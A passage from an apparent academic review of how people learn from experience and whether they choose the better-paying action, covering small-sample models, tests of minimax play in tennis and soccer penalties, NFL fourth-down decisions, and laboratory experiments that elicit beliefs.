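Even without rare events, small samples cause mistakes if payoffs vary. Suppose one action always pays 11 and another always pays 10. Any sample of both shows which is better. If the second action instead pays 19 or 1 with equal probability, it still averages 10, but a person who recalls one draw of it makes the wrong choice half the time. She does so 38 percent of the time if she recalls ten draws, and 25 percent if she recalls twenty.

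This is the payoff variability effect, in which people's choices move closer to an even split as payoffs vary more. A logit response to actual expected payoffs cannot produce it, because that rule depends only on the difference between the two expected payoffs, which is one point in both cases. The effect weakens payoff monotonicity without reversing it. When a payoff is equally likely to fall above or below its average by the same amount, small samples make the worse action look better at most half the time.

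In a 2014 review, Erev and Alvin Roth concluded that people quickly learn to maximize their expected payoff when the action that is best on average is also best most of the time. When one action is best on average but another is best most of the time, experience may not help.

A 2020 experiment by Ofir Yakobi, Doron Cohen, Eitan Naveh and Erev shows both cases. They tested whether a tax on a risky activity could push people towards an even riskier one. Online participants chose among three keys, marked A, B and C, for 100 rounds. Nobody told them what the keys would pay, but they saw all three payoffs after each choice. One group had the following options.

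| Option | Usual payoff | Chance of losing 20 instead | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 |
| Moderate risk, tax of 0.4 | 1.6 | 3% | 0.95 |
| Moderate risk, tax of 0.8 | 1.2 | 3% | 0.56 |
| High risk, untaxed | 1.5 | 6% | 0.21 |

With the lower tax, the moderate risk is best on average and in most rounds. With the higher tax, the safe option is best on average, but the high risk pays most in 94 percent of rounds. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) report in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* that most participants preferred the high risk to the safe option under the higher tax, and that losses of 20 rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per hundred choices.

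This is stronger evidence against payoff monotonicity than the choice between 3 and 32. The safe option paid nearly three times as much on average as the high-risk option. People also saw the payoffs from the keys they did not press, so avoiding a key could not have kept them from seeing its losses.

People who rely on a small sample might compare the options' averages, or they might just count which option wins more often. In the choice between a sure 3 and a gamble on 32, the sure 3 wins nine rounds out of ten, so someone who counted wins over many rounds would almost never take the gamble. Barron and Erev's participants took it 28 percent of the time. Still, *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003) found that a simple rule of comparing probabilities fitted their data surprisingly well. In one problem where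 the rule predicts indifference, people split 49 to 51.

The question has come up again in research on skewed payoffs. An option is left-skewed if it usually pays somewhat more than its average and occasionally pays far less. Investors seem to like the opposite, many small returns and a few large ones, but people in experiments on learning often prefer left-skewed options. Le Mens, Olschewski and Spektor, in *Frequent winners explain apparent skewness preferences in experience-based decisions*, attribute this preference to a habit of choosing whichever option wins more often. Vanunu and Newell (2025), in *The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions*, object that people favoured left-skewed options even in a study that controlled for the frequent winner. But participants in that study saw an array of possible rewards and chose between a random draw from it and a sure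 payoff, rather than comparing two options round after round. In *Reply to Vanunu and Newell* (2025), Olschewski and colleagues maintain that the frequent-winner effect is necessary to explain choices from experience.

### Waves after a rare outcome

*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* analyzes many learning experiments and finds a wave-like response to rare wins. The probability of choosing the risky option is fairly high in the first round after a rare win, falls to its lowest point in the second, rises for about 15 rounds, and then declines again. If people relied mainly on the last few outcomes, the win would make the gamble more attractive at once, and the attraction would then fade. Rare losses also produce a wave, but only when people see forgone payoffs.

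Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, suggest that people look for patterns. On this account, people recall earlier rounds that resembled the present one, perhaps because the same sequence of outcomes preceded both, and choose based on what happened next.

Searching for past rounds that followed the same recent outcomes can leave a small sample. Suppose someone has watched 100 rounds of a gamble that wins one time in ten, and looks for rounds that came after the same four outcomes she has just seen. If she has just seen four losses, about 66 past rounds qualify. If she has just seen a win followed by three losses, only about seven do, and the chance that none of those seven was a win is nearly even. She would therefore tend to neglect the rare win most when one has occurred recently, and give it more weight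 after a long run without one.

Looking for patterns makes sense when they exist, and Erev, Cohen and Yakobi accept that random sampling of past rounds may describe behaviour well only where there is no easy pattern to find. They illustrate this with a thought experiment, which has no data behind it. People choose between a button that pays 4 in every fifth round and loses 1 in the others, and a button that always pays nothing. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi expect most people to press the first button in round 100, because people would have noticed by then that a win follows four losses. A model that samples past rounds at random, with settings estimated from the tax experiment, predicts that only 29 percent would press it.

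### Small samples or short memories

People can also neglect rare events by forgetting them quickly. Spektor and Wulff (2021), in *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, reanalysed the tax experiment with the running-average form of reinforcement, in which an option's estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards each new payoff. If α is 0.1, a payoff still has more than a third of its original weight ten rounds later. If α is 0.9, the estimate depends almost entirely on the latest payoff. The person chooses the option with the highest estimate, except that with some fixed probability she picks at random.

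When fitted to the group as a whole, the rule had an α of 0.16 and accounted for average choices about as well as the small-sample models did. But almost no individual looked like this average. When Spektor and Wulff fitted the rule to each person separately, 32 percent had an α of at least 0.85, and 64 percent had one of at most 0.15. The first group, whom they called "myopic", moved towards the safe option immediately after a loss of 20, but the effect was gone one round later. In conditions with a tax, the myopic group averaged 3.1 such losses, compared with 1.8 in the other group.

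On this interpretation, most people use a long stretch of their experience, and a minority with very short memories accounts for much of the failure to choose the better-paying action. Average choice rates cannot show how far back a person's memory goes. Someone who relies on the last draw of the 32-point gamble and someone who relies on one randomly recalled draw will both take the gamble 10 percent of the time. Only the order of their choices distinguishes them, because the first person takes the gamble right after a win and the second takes it at random times.

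Erev, Cohen and Yakobi therefore kept Spektor and Wulff's rule for random errors but replaced the running average with the average of a random sample of past rounds. They estimated each participant's settings from choices at some tax levels and used them to predict that person's round-by-round choices at another. Random sampling predicted choices better than the running average for 157 of the 246 participants, or 64 percent.

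They also measured how much more often people chose an option after a round in which it had paid best than after other rounds. The median difference was 16 percentage points. Random sampling predicted about the same difference, but the running-average rule predicted 41 points. When they plotted this measure for each person, the participants did not fall into the two separate groups that Spektor and Wulff's account predicts.

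Habit may partly explain why fitting the running-average rule produced so many estimates of short memory. Participants repeated their previous choice about 80 percent of the time, more than either model predicted. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi simulated people who often repeated their last choice but otherwise followed the latest payoff almost exactly. When they fitted the running-average rule to a simulated group that repeated their last choice nine times in ten, the rule's estimated error rate rose from 1 to 70 percent, and its predictions of how often the group took risks became much worse. The sampling model was far less sensitive to repetition.

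The reply makes a good case that recency is weaker than Spektor and Wulff supposed. But the running-average rule still predicted better for about a third of participants, so the reply doesn't show that everyone samples at random. The best single sample size for each group was 10 or 20 rounds, which is still small when events are rare. A sample of 20 rounds misses a 3 percent event 54 percent of the time, and a sample of 10 misses a 6 percent event equally often.

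A later paper, *Contradictory Deviations From Maximization* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2023), casts doubt on the idea that a fixed group of people is short-sighted. In its preregistered comparison on 120 new tasks, models that sample from a wide range of past experience predicted best. Models predicted less well when they assumed that each person had a stable sample size. The same person apparently relies on more experience in some tasks and less in others.

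Both accounts imply that someone can see every payoff and still mostly choose the action with the lower average, so payoff monotonicity can fail under either. But they would call for different remedies. Reminding people of a recent accident should help those who forget quickly, and it may do less for those who can remember the accident but do not happen to think of it.

### Overestimating a loss and risking it anyway

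People may neglect a rare event because they underestimate its probability. Barron and Yechiam tested this by asking for estimates during the task. Twenty-four students chose for 100 rounds between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble that lost 20 points with probability 0.15, so the average loss was 3 points for both options. They saw the outcomes of both options in every round. After each choice in the second half, they estimated the chance of a 20-point loss in the next round.

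The average estimate was 27 percent, well above the true probability. Someone who believed this would expect to lose 5.4 points on average from the gamble and would prefer the sure loss of 3. But the students took the gamble 80 percent of the time. Estimates and choices conflicted for 15 of the 24 students, and all 15 overestimated the chance of the loss but chose as if it hardly mattered.

The same happened with a rare gain. Twenty students chose between 2.7 points for sure and a 15 percent chance of 18 points, which again have the same average. They estimated the chance of winning at 21 percent, which would make the gamble worth 3.8 points, but chose it only 23 percent of the time. All 20 showed this mismatch between estimate and choice.

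The options in these experiments paid the same on average, so the choices violate only the part of payoff monotonicity that requires equally good actions to be chosen equally often. They are stronger evidence against the view that people respond to believed payoffs, because if the estimates are the beliefs people act on, people mostly chose the action they believed was worse.

Barron and Yechiam conclude that judgement and choice are partly separate processes. Rare events come to mind easily when people estimate probabilities, but are missing from the small samples people rely on when they choose. Recent events also affected judgements and choices differently. Right after a 20-point loss, students thought another was less likely, yet took the gamble somewhat less often. In a survey after a period of suicide bombings in Israel, students said they had been more cautious on the day after a fatal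 attack, while a separate group judged another attack less likely on such days. The survey is weaker evidence, because it relied on memory and people may be cautious after an attack for reasons other than the probability of another.

Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same mismatch in three larger experiments but explained it differently. They argue that most people believe the losses follow a pattern, and so choose according to how likely they think a loss is in each round.

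In the gamble that loses 20, for example, the risk is worth taking if the chance of a loss is below 15 percent. Suppose someone puts that chance at 5 percent in eight rounds out of ten and at 90 percent in the other two. Her average estimate is 22 percent, which is too high. But she takes the gamble 80 percent of the time, because she takes it whenever she puts the chance at 5 percent. Each choice is the best one given her belief at that moment.

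Several of Szollosi and colleagues' results support this. About three quarters of participants gave estimates that rose or fell with the time since the last rare event. Eighty-three percent took the risk less often just after giving a higher estimate of the bad outcome. When the experimenters paid for accurate estimates as well as for choices, estimates of the bad outcome fell and people took the risk more often, clearly so in the largest experiment. Asked at the end how many rare events they had seen, people gave averages of about 15, when the true number was 18, so they had neither forgotten these events nor greatly inflated their number.

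The two explanations predict different behavior just after a rare loss. If choices follow beliefs, people who think another loss is unlikely should take more risks. Szollosi and colleagues found this over the first five rounds after a loss, but Barron and Yechiam found that people took fewer risks in the very next round. Both may be right if people briefly avoid risk after a surprising loss, then start to act on their expectations. Belief in patterns probably explains much of the mismatch, but a link between higher estimates of the chance of a loss and less risk-taking does not show that people chose the best action given each estimate.

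A fair test of accounts based on beliefs has to match each choice with the belief the person held when she made it. Comparing average choices with average beliefs can make people look inconsistent when they are not.

How people learn about the options may also matter. In *The Experience-Experience Gap*, participants learned from experience in two tasks. They preferred options with rare large gains in one task, but this preference disappeared or reversed in the other. The proposed reason is that only the task that produced the preference let them learn the full range of payoffs and their frequencies. If so, learning from experience does not by itself make people neglect rare events.

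### Prediction competitions

Small-sample models gained much of their reputation from open competitions. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) reports three, covering single choices from descriptions, single choices after sampling, and repeated choices with feedback. For each, the organizers drew problems at random, published the results of one experiment, and invited other researchers to predict the results of a second with new problems. This made it harder to win with a model that fit only a few hand-picked examples.

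Erev, Cohen and Yakobi recall that the organizers originally meant to compare versions of the running-average rule. Those models did poorly. The best models in this series of competitions assumed that people remember many past outcomes but base each choice on a small sample of them.

Later competitions mixed descriptions with experience. In the 2018 competition, participants read about two lotteries, chose between them repeatedly, and began to see the outcomes after the first few choices. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a set of 270 problems, 150 of them from a 2015 competition. Some problems left the probabilities of one option unknown. *How Many Mechanisms?*, a 2026 reanalysis, excludes these problems and still has 686 people with an average of 517 choices each.

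One baseline in the 2018 competition was adapted from BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), a model that had predicted well in 2015. Another, Psychological Forest, fed BEAST's predictions and the ideas behind it into a machine-learning algorithm. The winner, BEAST-GB, combined BEAST with machine learning in a similar way. Plonsky and colleagues report that it also outperforms deep learning models on large data sets of human choices. Psychological theory therefore still adds useful information that an algorithm does not easily find in the data.

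This success doesn't show that people rely on small samples alone. According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), BEAST combines partly biased mental sampling with sensitivity to expected values. In a simplified version, a person adds the difference between the options' expected values to the difference between their average payoffs in her sample. Suppose she chooses between 3 for sure and a one-in-ten chance of 32. The gamble's expected value is higher by 0.2. If she recalls five draws without a win, the sure payoff is better by 3 in her sample, so she takes it. If the prize were 100, the gamble's expected value would be higher by 7, and she would take the gamble despite the same sample.

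## The view that skilled players make payoffs equal, and the evidence from sport

The theories described so far explain how often a person chooses an action by its actual, past or perceived payoff. Nash equilibrium gives a different explanation when two skilled players have opposite interests. If a tennis player won more points by serving to one side, she would serve there more often, her opponent would come to expect it, and the advantage would disappear. Against a competent opponent, every action a player still uses therefore has the same expected payoff. How often she uses each one depends on her opponent's payoffs rather than her own, as in the equilibrium of the 80/20 game.

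Economists call the claim that people play this way the minimax hypothesis. A minimax strategy keeps the most an opponent can win as low as possible. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, minimax strategies are also the Nash equilibrium strategies. The hypothesis implies that a player succeeds equally often with every action she uses, and that she chooses independently each time, so her last choice doesn't help predict her next one.

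Laboratory tests have mostly gone against the hypothesis, perhaps because the subjects were inexperienced. Walker and Wooders (2001) argue in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* that people can learn the rules of such a game in minutes but may need far longer than an experiment lasts to play it well. Professional athletes have practised for years, and their opponents punish predictable choices.

### Three predictions for success rates

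Walker and Wooders describe a tennis point as a small game. The server sends the ball to one side of the receiver, who guesses the side and leans that way. Each cell gives the server's chance of winning the point. The numbers are hypothetical but resemble those in professional play.

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve right | 73% | 49% |

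If the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, the server wins 65 percent of points whether serving left or right. The server must serve left 53 percent of the time to make the receiver indifferent too.

Suppose the server favours the left. Her success on each side depends on how the receiver leans, and three accounts of behaviour predict different results.

| Account | Receiver leans left | Server wins on the left | Server wins on the right |
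|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 67% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Noisy response | 60% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Systematic error | 75% | 63.3% | 67.0% |

If players respond noisily, the receiver leans left slightly too rarely, and the server exploits this imperfectly by serving left more often. In every payoff-monotone profile of this game, the server serves left more than half the time and wins more often there. If the error is systematic, the server serves left too often out of habit or a mistaken belief, and wins less often there because the receiver has noticed.

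Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) emphasize in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* that equal success rates are evidence of the receiver's skill more than the server's. When the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, the server wins 65 percent of points with any mix of left and right serves.

### Tennis serves

Walker and Wooders recorded first serves in ten important tennis matches between leading male players. They divided each match into four contests, one for each server and half of the court, because a player may do better serving from one half. The 40 contests included 3,026 serves to the left or right. Servers won 64 percent of points after serving left and 65 percent after serving right. The two rates differed significantly at the 5 percent level in only one contest, and chance alone would produce about two.

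Many servers strongly favoured one side. At Wimbledon in 1974, Stan Smith served left 87 percent of the time from one half of the court. He won 68 percent of those points and 70 percent of the others.

Servers favoured one side in 37 of the 40 contests. Of those 37, they won more often on the favoured side in 18 and less often in 19. Noisy response and systematic error would both predict a less even split, although samples this small could hide a modest tendency in either direction.

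Students did much worse on the same test. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs each played a card game 105 times. Ten of the 50 players won significantly more often with one kind of card than with another, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

Low statistical power limits what the tennis result can show. If receivers in the example leaned left half the time instead of two thirds, servers would win 68.5 percent of points on the left and 61 percent on the right. Walker and Wooders calculate that their main test would miss this difference 42 percent of the time. If receivers leaned left 60 percent of the time, the gap would be three percentage points, and in simulations by Gauriot and colleagues, the test misses a gap that size more than nine times in ten.

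Gauriot and colleagues therefore assembled 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by ball-tracking cameras. They also devised a more powerful test, which detected a gap of 0.75 percentage points 85 percent of the time with 7,000 simulated contests. The table gives their averages. Players serve from two halves of the court, the deuce court and the ad court, and get a second serve if they miss the first.

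| Serves | Favoured side | Share | Points won there | Points won on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, first, deuce court | Right | 55% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Men, first, ad court | Right | 54% | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Men, second, deuce court | Right | 70% | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| Men, second, ad court | Right | 67% | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| Women, first, deuce court | Right | 53% | 56.6% | 57.9% |
| Women, first, ad court | Left | 52% | 56.6% | 56.0% |
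| Women, second, deuce court | Right | 61% | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Women, second, ad court | Right | 59% | 46.1% | 44.3% |

The favoured side won more often in three of the eight rows and less often in five. The test did not come close to rejecting equal success rates for men, but the result for women was less clear. Because the test has a random element, Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times, and it rejected equality for women's first serves in 45 percent of the runs. The rejections came from matches in which the receiver ranked below the median. Higher-ranked women equalized their opponents' success rates.

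Gauriot and colleagues suspect that men face stronger selection. Men serve faster, so a man who leaned the wrong way too often might never reach this level. This explanation is a conjecture, but the difference between higher- and lower-ranked women is good evidence that skill matters.

The men's figures are hard to explain as noisy response. In the third row, men served right 70 percent of the time, but even allowing for sampling error, the right could have been better by at most about half a percentage point. Under the logit rule, players who turned so small an advantage into a 70/30 split would have to be extremely sensitive to payoffs. With an advantage of five percentage points, they would choose the better side almost 5,000 times as often as the other. Pooled figures for hundreds of players cannot settle the matter, but it is more plausible that the men's frequencies had little to do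 with differences in their own payoffs.

The minimax hypothesis also predicts that players choose the side of each serve independently of earlier serves, and the data fit this prediction poorly. Both men and women switch sides too often. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that a man who splits his serves evenly overall goes right again only 42 percent of the time after serving right, and a woman only 34 percent. Higher-ranked men are less predictable than lower-ranked ones.

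Players may therefore be following habits or rules of thumb rather than randomizing. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* considers rules in which the next serve depends on earlier serves and how well they went. If servers move towards serves that have been working and receivers adjust, success rates could end up nearly equal without anyone calculating an equilibrium. Servers' choices would then have followed payoffs throughout, even though the average success rates would not show it.

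### Penalty kicks

In soccer, a penalty taker and a goalkeeper choose sides at almost the same moment. The course slides *Data*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, give scoring rates from 1,417 professional penalties.

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 58% | 95% |
| Kick right | 93% | 70% |

A kick to the right is harder to stop when the goalkeeper guesses correctly, so he has to guard that side more. In equilibrium, the goalkeeper dives right 58 percent of the time and the kicker aims right 62 percent of the time. The kicker scores about 80 percent of the time on either side.

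Palacios-Huerta (2003) reports in *Professionals play minimax* that scoring rates were statistically identical across sides and that players' choices were serially independent. He tested 22 kickers, each with at least 30 penalties. According to Gauriot and colleagues, only two had rates that differed significantly, and chance would produce about one. But these tests have little power. If a player's true scoring rates were 90 percent on one side and 70 percent on the other, a test based on 20 kicks to each side would miss the difference more often than not.

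Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose had even fewer kicks per player in their 2002 study of 459 penalties in the top French and Italian leagues, so they concentrated on predictions that still hold after pooling different players. They found, as predicted, that kickers aim at the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there. The evidence on equal scoring rates was weaker. Gauriot and colleagues report that, of 27 kickers with at least five kicks, five had scoring rates that differed at the 10 percent level, when 2.7 would be expected if the rates were equal.

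### What pooling can create and conceal

Pooling kicks against different goalkeepers can produce a difference in scoring rates that no player could exploit. Suppose a kicker takes 100 penalties against a strong goalkeeper, 70 of them to the left, and scores 70 percent of the time on either side. He takes another 100 against a weak goalkeeper, 30 of them to the left, and scores 90 percent of the time on either side. His pooled scoring rate is 76 percent on the left and 84 percent on the right, even though neither side was better against either goalkeeper, because more of his kicks to the right were against the weak one.

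*Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* documents this problem using repeated penalties between the same pairs of players. Most players' choices were consistent with equilibrium when the analysis treated each opponent separately. Treating opponents as identical produced false differences in scoring rates.

Pooling can also hide real differences. If left serves win 70 percent of points in one situation and 60 percent in another, and right serves do the reverse, both may average 65 percent. A server could raise that to 70 percent by choosing the better serve in each situation.

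Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, argue that earlier studies missed differences of this kind. They include serves aimed at the receiver's body and allow success to depend on the score and on previous serves. For example, repeating a serve may make it more accurate but may also help the receiver return it, so some dependence between successive serves could be consistent with equilibrium.

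They studied ten pairings of a server and a receiver among six men who had been ranked first in the world. They found unequal chances of winning the point in nine of the ten pairings. When they left previous serves out of the analysis, they found unequal chances in only two, much as in the earlier research.

Tennis scoring turns a small advantage on each point into a larger advantage in each game. A server who wins 50 percent of points wins half of her service games, but one who wins 55 percent of points wins 62 percent. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the best available choice of serves would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent, if Djokovic didn't adapt.

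The size of that gain is doubtful, because a strategy chosen for looking best in estimated success rates will partly exploit chance patterns in the data. Anderson and colleagues tested their strategies on many simulated sets of success rates, but they drew these around the same estimates. They also say that the ultimate test would be a field experiment. The evidence that success varies with recent serves is more convincing than the estimate of how much players could gain.

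The explanation for the errors supports the view that people respond to the payoffs they believe they face. In most cases, the best-fitting model assumed that servers try to win the current point and choose almost optimally given their beliefs about how well each serve works, but those beliefs are wrong.

### Pitches, passes and goalkeepers

The largest contrary study, Kovash and Levitt's *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009), examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 National Football League plays. It found that pitchers throw too many fastballs and that football teams run too often when they should pass. Both also alternated between choices too much. Correcting these errors might add as many as two wins a season for a baseball team and more than half a win for a football team.

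Both findings contradict equal payoffs, but only the fastball finding also contradicts payoff monotonicity. Pitchers throw fastballs more than any other pitch, so if fastballs do worse than the alternatives, pitchers favour an inferior action. Teams already pass more often than they run. If passes also do better, teams favour the better action but don't use it enough to make the payoffs equal, which is consistent with noisy response.

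Anyone making these comparisons has to distinguish average from marginal success. An action's average success rate covers every occasion on which people used it. Its marginal success rate covers only the occasions on which they might just as well have chosen something else, and whether they would gain by using the action more depends on this marginal rate. A pitcher who is close to giving the batter a free base often throws a fastball because it is easier to control. Batters do well in that situation whatever he throws, so fastballs could have poor average results without being a mistake.

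Goalkeepers are a popular example of systematic error. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 penalties and concluded that goalkeepers would do best to stay in the centre. They dived 94 percent of the time, according to *Goalkeeper Science* (Thompson, 2008). tutor2u's *Penalty shoot outs and economic decisions* gives their chances of a save as 33.3 percent in the centre, 14.2 percent on the left and 12.6 percent on the right.

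Bar-Eli and colleagues suggest that goalkeepers dive because diving is the norm, so a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still than to one who dived. In a survey reported by the British Psychological Society, 15 goalkeepers said that their position would affect how bad they felt about a goal, and 11 of them said they would feel worse if they had stayed in the centre. If a goalkeeper's payoff includes this regret, diving may be less of a mistake than it appears from the save rates.

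The British Psychological Society also notes that kickers would soon aim for the sides if goalkeepers started staying in the centre. That is surely right, but it doesn't explain why the gap exists, because in equilibrium goalkeepers would already stay in the centre often enough to remove it.

A bigger weakness is the small sample. Goalkeepers stayed put for only about 18 of the 286 kicks, so if 33.3 percent is the share of those kicks they saved, they made about six saves. A 95 percent confidence interval for that share would run from about 13 to 59 percent. *Should I stay or should I go?* rejects the claim of an action bias altogether, using Bar-Eli and colleagues' own data, those of Chiappori and his co-authors, and 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga.

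### Fourth down

The clearest case of professionals preferring the worse action is the fourth-down decision in American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it is still short after three, it can kick the ball, either to score a field goal or to push the opponent back with a punt. It can also "go for it" by using the last down to try to gain the remaining yards. The team keeps the ball if it succeeds and hands it over if it fails.

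Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, estimated how each fourth-down option affects a football team's chance of winning. According to Postrel's *Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*, he found that a team at midfield does better on average by going for it than by kicking if it needs five yards or less. Even ten yards from its own goal line, a team should go for it if it needs three yards or less. But teams almost always kicked early in the game. In one situation described in phys.org's *Study: Football coaches are conservative* (2006), trying for a touchdown instead of a field goal would have raised the chance of winning by about three percentage points, but every team in the sample kicked.

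Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer estimated their chances of success from third-down plays. This avoids relying only on the unusual cases in which teams went for it, but defences may play differently on fourth down. Adams, an economist who reanalysed the data, questions whether Romer showed that teams punt too often. Aaron Schatz, a football analyst quoted by Scientific American, predicted that defences would adjust if teams went for it more often, changing the success rate.

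Coaches were slow to change. Scientific American reports that fourth-down attempts held fairly steady between 2002 and 2006. According to Fox Sports, there were still only 451 in 2014. By 2024 there were 766, and the success rate had risen from 46 to 57 percent. ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020) reports that teams needing one yard went for it less than half the time in 2017 and 69 percent of the time early in the 2020 season. In 2025, teams averaged a record 30.75 attempts, up from 16.72 ten years earlier, according to PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*.

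The rising success rate illustrates the difference between average and marginal success. If 451 of the attempts in 2024 had succeeded at the 2014 rate of 46 percent, the 315 additional attempts would have succeeded about 73 percent of the time. The 2014 average would then have badly understated what teams could gain from trying more often, perhaps because many of the attempts that year came from losing teams with no other choice. Offences may also have improved, so 73 percent is only a rough estimate. But defences did not adjust enough to lower the success rate.

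NFL coaches still don't always go for it on fourth down when doing so would improve their chance of winning. The Los Angeles Rams' *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs* covers fourth downs on which going for it would raise the team's chance of winning by at least one percentage point. Head coach Sean McVay used to go for it on less than 30 percent of them, the lowest rate in the league. His rate later rose to just under 60 percent, which ranked only 13th.

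In many fourth-down situations one option was clearly better, so the evidence does not test mixing in the way that serves and penalties do. Coaches mostly chose the worse option for years, despite competition and high stakes. They may have misjudged the odds, or cared about being blamed for a failed gamble as well as about winning. The later change fits mistaken beliefs well, but it would also follow if owners and fans had stopped blaming coaches for failed gambles.

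### From the field to the laboratory

If professionals equalize payoffs because they understand games of this kind, they should also do so in an unfamiliar game with the same structure. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional soccer players played close to equilibrium in abstract laboratory games.

Others dispute this. Gauriot and colleagues note that John Wooders reanalysed the soccer players' data and found them inconsistent with equilibrium, and that Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not replicate the original result. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2009), Levitt, List and Reiley also had professionals play against preprogrammed computers and fill in questionnaires afterwards. They concluded that the professionals most likely could not transfer their skill at randomizing from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one.

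In a related experiment, Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff had expert chess players play the centipede game. Gauriot and colleagues report that these players, who might seem well prepared to reason back from the game's last turn, played much like ordinary students.

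## Experiments that measure beliefs as well as choices

Researchers cannot tell from a football coach's decisions alone whether he punts too often because he misjudges the odds. In a laboratory, they can ask each person what she expects others to do, use her prediction to calculate the expected payoff of each action, and check whether she chooses the action with the higher expected payoff.

### Paying people to say what they believe

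Experimenters pay for accurate predictions so that people have a reason to think about them. Goeree and Louis describe one method in *Online Appendices B–G for M Equilibrium*. A player places a marker on a line from 0 to 100 percent to show how likely she thinks it is that her opponent will choose action A. The computer then picks two random points on the line. The correct answer is 100 if the opponent chooses A and 0 otherwise. She can win a prize if her marker is closer to the correct answer than at least one of the random points.

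Under this rule, she is most likely to win if she reports her true belief. If she thinks A is 70 percent likely, her chance of winning is 79 percent if she reports 70, 75 percent if she reports 50, and 70 percent if she reports 100. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, as with payment in probability points.

Small errors cost very little, though. Reporting 60 instead of 70 lowers her chance of winning the prize by only one percentage point. The prize was 60 points, and 250 points were worth a euro, so the error costs her less than a quarter of a cent on average. Few people would think hard about whether to report 60 or 70 for so little money.

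Answers may also depend on how the experimenter asks. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that reported beliefs shift with an uninformative default suggested by the question's design, even when the payment rule rewards honesty. Asking can also change the choices that the beliefs are meant to explain, because a player may think harder about the game after being asked about her opponent.

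### Six versions of the 80/20 game

Friedman and Ward ran an experiment that deals with several of these problems. They used the 80/20 game and five variants, in which player 1 earned 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1 instead of 80 when the players chose U and L. The other payoffs stayed the same, with player 1 earning 20 when they chose D and R, and player 2 earning 20 in the other two cases.

The 164 participants were students at Columbia University and Barnard College, and each kept the same role throughout. They first played 20 rounds in which they only chose actions, and each of the six games came up twice. Then 110 of them played 40 belief rounds, in which each game came up five times. In a belief round, a student stated the probability that a randomly selected person in the other role had chosen a particular action in the earlier rounds, then chose an action against one of those recorded choices.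 The other 54 students played the same 40 rounds without stating beliefs. Other games filled the remaining rounds in both parts, and the same game never came up twice within three rounds.

Nobody learned any results until the end, and the student's opponents had already chosen. A student who gave different answers about the same game therefore could not have been reacting to new information or to a change in her opponents' behavior.

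The table compares choices in the opening rounds with the median beliefs that students later stated about them.

| Player 1's payoff from U and L | U chosen | Player 2's belief about U | L chosen | Player 1's belief about L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| 40 | 42% | 69% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 51% | 33% | 66% | 65% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 74% | 70% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 74% | 70% |
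| 1 | 31% | 10% | 74% | 74% |

### Player 2 followed her beliefs, even when they were wrong

Player 2 has the easier choice. Her payoffs are the same in all six games, and R is better for her whenever she thinks U is more likely than D. In 85 percent of the belief rounds, she chose the action that was better given her stated belief.

To test monotonicity, Friedman and Ward estimated how often player 2 chose L at each level of belief about U. If she followed her beliefs, she should have chosen L more than half the time when she thought the probability of U was below 50 percent, and less than half the time when she thought it was above. They found no belief at which she chose the worse action significantly more than half the time.

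Responsiveness is harder to test, because people who hold different beliefs may also differ in other ways. Friedman and Ward therefore compared each student's answers with her own average for the same game. When a student raised her estimate of U by one percentage point, her probability of choosing L fell by 0.4 to 1 percentage point. This held even for estimates at least 30 points from 50 percent, where it was already clear which action was better. For example, a student was less likely to choose L when she thought U had a probability of 95 percent than when she thought it was 85 percent. A rule that depends only on the ranking of payoffs cannot explain this.

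Player 2 expected player 1 to try for the large payoff far more often than player 1 did, and Friedman and Ward rejected the hypothesis that her median belief was correct in every game. But she got the direction of most changes right. As player 1's payoff from U fell, player 2 expected U less often, and player 1 generally chose it less often.

In the game with a payoff of 40, player 2's better-paying action depended on whether payoffs were calculated from player 1's actual choices or from player 2's beliefs about them. Player 1 chose U 42 percent of the time, so L paid player 2 an average of 11.6 and R paid 8.4. But player 2's median belief was that player 1 would choose U 69 percent of the time, in which case L would pay 6.2 and R would pay 13.8. Player 2 chose R 78 percent of the time in the belief rounds, which violated payoff monotonicity under the actual payoffs but satisfied it under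 the believed payoffs.

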